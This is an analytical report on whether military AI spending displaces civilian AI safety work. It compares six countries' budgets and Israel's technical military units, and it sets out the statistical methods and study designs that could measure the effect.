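Israel conscripts most of its Jewish citizens at 18, and the armed forces choose some of the most able for technical units. The best known is Unit 8200, which intercepts and analyses communications. Talpiot, a small programme, puts recruits through a science degree and then into military research, in return for much longer service. These recruits learn to write software and attack computer systems at an age when most engineers elsewhere are still students, and they usually leave the forces in their twenties.

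Many veterans of Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, go into business. Gil Shwed, for example, helped to found the cybersecurity company Check Point in 1993. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) names Israel and South Korea among the places with increasingly lively industries in AI for both civilian and military use. She argues that high defence spending could help smaller countries' AI industries to grow, as it once helped Silicon Valley, but she calls her conclusions "inevitably speculative". Her argument is about AI industries as a whole, so it would hold even if none of the growth were in safety.

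Success stories like Check Point can't show how much the military training contributed, because the units pick people who would probably have done well anyway. Suppose 5% of a unit's former members start a technology company, compared with 1% of other conscripts overall and 4% of equally talented people who served elsewhere. Of the four-point gap between the unit and other conscripts, the unit added only one point, and selection accounts for the other three.

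A fairer test would compare recruits who barely passed the selection exams with those who barely failed. Even that test would combine the effects of the skills and the useful contacts that former members gain. An AI safety institute benefits from an engineer's skill in finding software flaws but would have little use for contacts among investors.

Some talented Israelis do go into AI evaluation. Irregular, an Israeli-founded company formerly called Pattern Labs, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Service in a technical military unit would be the best preparation for this kind of evaluation. But one company is weak evidence that many do this work. Israel's large cybersecurity industry also trains people for it, and competes with evaluators for the people who leave the units.

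Even a small share of former members could matter. If the technical units released 1,000 people a year and 1% of them went into AI evaluation, the field would gain ten people a year, more than South Korea's AI Safety Institute had when it opened. They would know more about hacking than about subjects like deception or how chatbots influence their users, so they would strengthen safety work that involves hacking far more than the rest.

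Israel itself may offer them few public jobs in the field. It was not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, which suggests that it had no similar institute at the time. Military AI work has been better organised since January 2025, when the defence ministry created an administration for AI and autonomy. Israel keeps much of its intelligence spending secret, so its published defence budget can't show how much it spends on military AI.

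Governments can also recall people to the military in wartime after they have finished their service. Israel called up several hundred thousand reservists after the attack of 7 October 2023, many of them technology workers. If two members of a ten-person evaluation team were away for three months, the team would lose 5% of its working time that year, and probably more of its output if they were its only experts on a subject. They would stay on the payroll, so the loss would not appear in headcount or spending figures.

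## Can national data show cause and effect?

The figures for the six countries can't show whether military AI spending displaces civilian safety work. Only two have usable figures for both, and even with complete figures from ten countries, a study would miss a moderate effect about two times in three. Researchers would learn more by tracking individual specialists, job vacancies and grant applications, as economists have already done in other parts of AI.

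### The six countries side by side

| Country | Military AI spending | Civilian safety institute | Direction of change | Quality of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in 2026; $113.1 billion for AI and drones in 2027 | Up to $10 million a year; less than a third of the UK institute's staff | Military up sharply, institute flat | Good for the institute; military categories keep changing |
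| United Kingdom | £75 million a year labelled AI; about £1.25 billion a year for autonomous systems | £66 million in 2025/26; more than 100 technical staff | Both up | Good |
| France | About €286 million a year | No separate budget or headcount | Military up; institute opened in 2025 | Good for defence, poor for evaluation |
| South Korea | No comparable figure | Opened with 8 staff, about 30 planned; no budget figure | Military centre and institute both opened in 2024 | Poor |
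| China | $535.5 million in known contracts, 2023–24 | A network of existing organisations | Contract notices up, safety work unknown | Very poor |
| Israel | Mostly secret | Apparently none in late 2024 | Unknown | Very poor |

The United States has a much larger military programme than Britain but a smaller civilian AI safety institute, which suggests displacement. The US request for autonomous systems in 2026 was 1,340 times its institute's budget, while Britain's planned yearly spending on them is about 19 times its institute's budget.

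Changes over time suggest the opposite. Britain increased both kinds of spending in 2026, and France and South Korea each set up a military AI body and a civilian safety institute within about a year. Someone could use the same table to argue for either crowding out or crowding in.

The American ratio also depends heavily on definitions. Widder and colleagues put military AI research, development and testing at $1.8 billion. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, which includes orders the government may never place. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress allows the centre $10 million, and NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI as a whole. Either could be the civilian figure. Depending on which figures are used, military spending is between 33 and 9,000 times civilian spending.

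Even the comparison between the two institutes depends on what is counted. The American centre has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), or closer to one-sixth with its loan included.

The direction of American military AI spending is clearer than its size. IBM reports that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose by 1,605% from 2024, which implies a 2024 value of about $5.3 billion. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, also found a steep rise concentrated in defence.

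### Why the two can rise together

The AI boom and foreign threats can raise military AI spending and civilian AI safety spending at the same time, as Sputnik raised spending on both missiles and NASA. More capable models are more useful to armies and more dangerous if misused, so a government may fund drones and tests of whether models can aid cyberattacks in the same budget.

National data can hide real displacement when the same events raise both military and safety spending. Suppose every extra £100 million of military AI spending takes £1 million from safety work, but the events that prompt the military spending also lead the government to add £3 million for safety. Safety budgets would then rise by £2 million for each extra £100 million of military spending. The data would show crowding in, although safety work would have received more money without the military programme.

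Safety work could also influence military spending. If an institute shows that a model can break into computer networks, a defence ministry may decide to buy the model.

Tracking changes over time doesn't help much yet, because the oldest safety institutes date from 2023. Kraemer and colleagues studied defence research using only countries with at least 30 years of data, and found that its effect on private research peaked around the ninth year. Safety institutes won't have 30 years of data until 2053. If they respond equally slowly to military AI spending, the effects of spending in 2026 will peak around 2035.

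Secrecy adds a further bias, because countries don't leave spending out of their published figures at random. If a government classifies more of its AI work as its programmes grow, its published military spending will rise more slowly than its actual spending.

### How many countries would it take?

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to +1 (they always rise together). With only two countries, the correlation is always exactly −1 or +1 as long as the countries differ on both figures, so comparing Britain and the United States can't test whether the two quantities are related.

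The usual test asks whether a correlation as strong as the one observed would appear less than 5% of the time if the two quantities were unrelated. For a correlation *r* among *n* countries, the test statistic is:

*t* = *r* × √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With ten countries, *t* has to exceed about 2.31 in size, so *r* must be above 0.63 or below −0.63. The table shows how often the test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 in size, which is a substantial relationship by the standards of social science:

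| Number of countries | Correlation needed to pass | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | about 20% |
| 10 | 0.63 | about 33% |
| 20 | 0.44 | about 65% |
| 30 | 0.36 | about 80% |

The international network of AI safety institutes began with ten members, so ten is a realistic sample size. If a study of those ten found "no significant effect", that would be poor evidence that military spending is harmless.

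If the true correlation is −0.3, a study of ten countries can reach statistical significance only by finding a correlation at least twice as strong, so published significant results would exaggerate the harm. One unusual country could also produce the whole result. The United States is a likely candidate because its military spending is so much larger than any other country's.

Adding years increases the number of observations, but budgets change slowly, so three years of figures from ten countries provide much less information than 30 independent observations would.

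### Borrowing the method from defence research

Moretti and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using predicted defence funding, an example of what economists call a shift-share instrument. The shifts are changes that affect many places or industries at once, and the shares measure how exposed each one is. For place or industry *i*, the instrument adds up each shift *g* multiplied by the local share *s*:

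*z*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ₁*g*₁ + *s*ᵢ₂*g*₂ + …

*A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) describes two conditions under which the method can work. One is that there are many shifts and they are as good as random. The other is that the shares are unrelated to other causes of change, so places with high and low shares would have followed the same trend without the shifts.

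One of their examples, a study by Franklin and colleagues (2023), is close to displacement. It covered a programme in Addis Ababa that offered well-paid public jobs to people in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Franklin and colleagues measured each local labour market's exposure to the programme by the share of its workers who commuted from those neighbourhoods. Private wages rose considerably in the more exposed markets, as one would expect if public hiring made workers scarcer.

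Nobody hands out military AI money at random, and it comes in a few large decisions. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018) requires many shocks whose effects are spread widely. Borusyak and colleagues recommend checking this with the "effective number of shifts", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared average shares. Suppose researchers divided AI into five specialties and tracked defence spending on each. If the average safety group had 80% of its staff in language models and 5% in each of the other four, the effective number would be:

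1 / (0.8² + 4 × 0.05²) ≈ 1.5

Five separate budgets would provide little more evidence than one.

Stable shares are also hard to find. Moretti and colleagues had American industry shares only up to 2003 and kept them fixed for later years. Fixed shares are reasonable for aerospace, which receives a large share of defence research money every decade. But the 2027 request for the Pentagon's drone group, DAWG, was about 240 times the group's 2026 funding, so its old share would not have helped predict the request. In the same budget, the White House proposed cutting Pentagon research by about a third, or $4.5 billion, according to Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026).

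Researchers can't solve this just by measuring the shares in a different year. Shares from before the AI build-up will give weak predictions, and military money may already have changed later shares, for example by drawing specialists to cities with defence contractors.

Using the shares alone as evidence doesn't work well either. A city with many software engineers is exposed to military hiring, but also to commercial AI hiring and changes in visa rules. Borusyak and colleagues call such shares "generic" and advise against relying on them. A better measure might be the share of a university's AI researchers who already had defence grants or security clearances, since a military expansion should affect them more than a commercial boom would.

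Commercial shocks would still be a problem. Moretti and colleagues could remove worldwide changes in an industry because they compared the same industry across many countries. The same adjustment would leave much of the commercial AI boom in the data, because the boom is much stronger in the United States than in most other countries. The sample would also be much smaller. Six countries, one field and three years would give 18 combinations, compared with up to 15,548 combinations of country, industry and year in Moretti and colleagues' data.

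Finally, an average effect could hide opposite effects in different places. Open research grants might help safety work at one university while a classified contract harms it at another. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) warns that neither version of the method performs well when effects vary in this way.

### The closest estimates from AI

Economists have not published a direct estimate of how military AI spending affects civilian safety work. The closest evidence on government AI contracts comes from Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software for the police.

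In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) followed these firms before and after their first police contract from an area with recent political unrest. Within two years, the firms had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. The gain included products for commercial customers. Firms without contracts showed no detectable loss, even those based in the same places as the winners.

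A companion study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), examined why contracts might help. A firm can use the same data and trained algorithms for police and commercial products, but an engineer can't work on both at once. A contract therefore crowds in commercial work only if the shared data are worth more than the lost staff time. To test this, the researchers compared contracts from police forces in areas with many surveillance cameras per person to contracts from areas with few. The contracts with more data led to about two more commercial products over three years.

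These results are good evidence that government AI contracts can increase commercial AI work, but they don't apply well to military spending or safety. Much military data is classified, so a company may be unable to use it in civilian products. A firm could also release 48.6% more software while doing less testing. Like the comparison of American states, this study can't detect a nationwide rise in pay.

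*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) shows how displacement can happen in computer security without anyone leaving the field. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Outside researchers who earn money by reporting flaws did not get access. The study found that researchers who had worked only on those companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They were just as likely to remain active.

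Access to an AI model, not defence spending, caused the change, but a count of active researchers would not have shown it. A study of safety researchers therefore needs to record what they work on as well as whom they work for.

Mosk could measure the change within months because public databases record when each flaw was published, whose software it affected and usually who found it. There is no comparable public record of AI safety work.

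### Four studies that could find an effect

Researchers could get round many of the problems with national data by studying smaller units. The table lists four feasible designs:

| Study | Data needed | Sign of displacement | Sign of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers before and after large defence awards | Each safety researcher's employer and subject, every year | Researchers near the award leave civilian safety work faster than similar colleagues elsewhere, and nobody replaces them | Groups near the award train or hire more civilian safety researchers |
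| Applicants just above and below a cut-off for defence grants | Scores, funding decisions, and later staff and publications | Narrow winners do less civilian safety work than narrow losers | Narrow winners do more |
| Hiring at safety institutes around budget changes | Pay, time to fill each post, refused offers and leavers' next jobs | Posts that defence also recruits for become harder to fill than other posts | More qualified people apply, including people trained by defence |
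| Waiting times on shared computers | When each job was submitted and started, its size and its subject | Safety projects wait longer after large military chip orders | Waits shorten as military-funded machines open to civilians |

*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) offers a model for the research on careers. The Pentagon cut its funding of American university research by nearly two-thirds between 1970 and the mid-1970s. The paper compares early-career scientists whom the Pentagon had funded in 1970 with their peers. The funded scientists were more likely to leave universities, often for industry. Universities also ended up with fewer scientists and produced fewer doctorates and less research.

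Academic research shrank after the cuts, which suggests that defence money had been building capacity. If the Pentagon had only been occupying scientists who would otherwise have done civilian work at universities, the cuts should have freed them to do it. But an increase in spending doesn't simply have the opposite effect of a cut, because new military money can draw people away from civilian work in its first year, long before it has trained any new ones.

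A career study also has to show that the groups were similar beforehand. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) compared scientists affected by tensions between the United States and China with a control group. The two groups left academia at similar rates before 2019, so a later difference was more likely to reflect the tensions.

Finding enough people to study would be difficult. Suppose 91% of safety researchers normally stay in civilian safety work each year, but only 85% do so near a large defence award. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 900 people, 450 in each group. That is nearly half of the 2,000 people who might work on AI safety worldwide. Some would also disappear from public records when they joined classified projects. If 10 of 100 researchers disappeared from the records, the number who had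 moved to defence could be anywhere from zero to ten.

Comparing grant applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff is fairer, because a group that scores 70 and wins funding is probably much like one that scores 69 and doesn't. Howell and colleagues used this approach to study the Air Force's small-business programme. This comparison can mislead if winners hire from losers. Suppose two university groups have ten safety researchers each, and the winner hires two people from the loser. The winner now has 12 and the loser eight, so the comparison shows a gain of four even though the total is still 20.

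The time it takes to fill a post is a better measure of hiring difficulty than the number of vacancies, because an institute advertises more posts when its budget grows. Researchers could compare posts that need a security clearance with posts open to foreigners, for whom defence employers rarely compete. If the average time to fill a post rose from 90 days to 150 for cleared staff after a military expansion, and from 80 to 110 for other staff, the 30-day difference between the two increases would be a rough estimate of the effect of defence hiring. Commercial demand for cleared specialists could also cause part of that difference, so it would be important to check which jobs leavers took next.

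Waiting times would be the hardest to interpret because they also depend on new machines, new users and how much computing time each project receives. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to permanently establish the National AI Research Resource in law, according to Roll Call. If the programme published its usage records by subject, researchers could at least compare safety projects with other AI projects on the same machines. But if a large military order delayed both equally, the comparison would show no effect.
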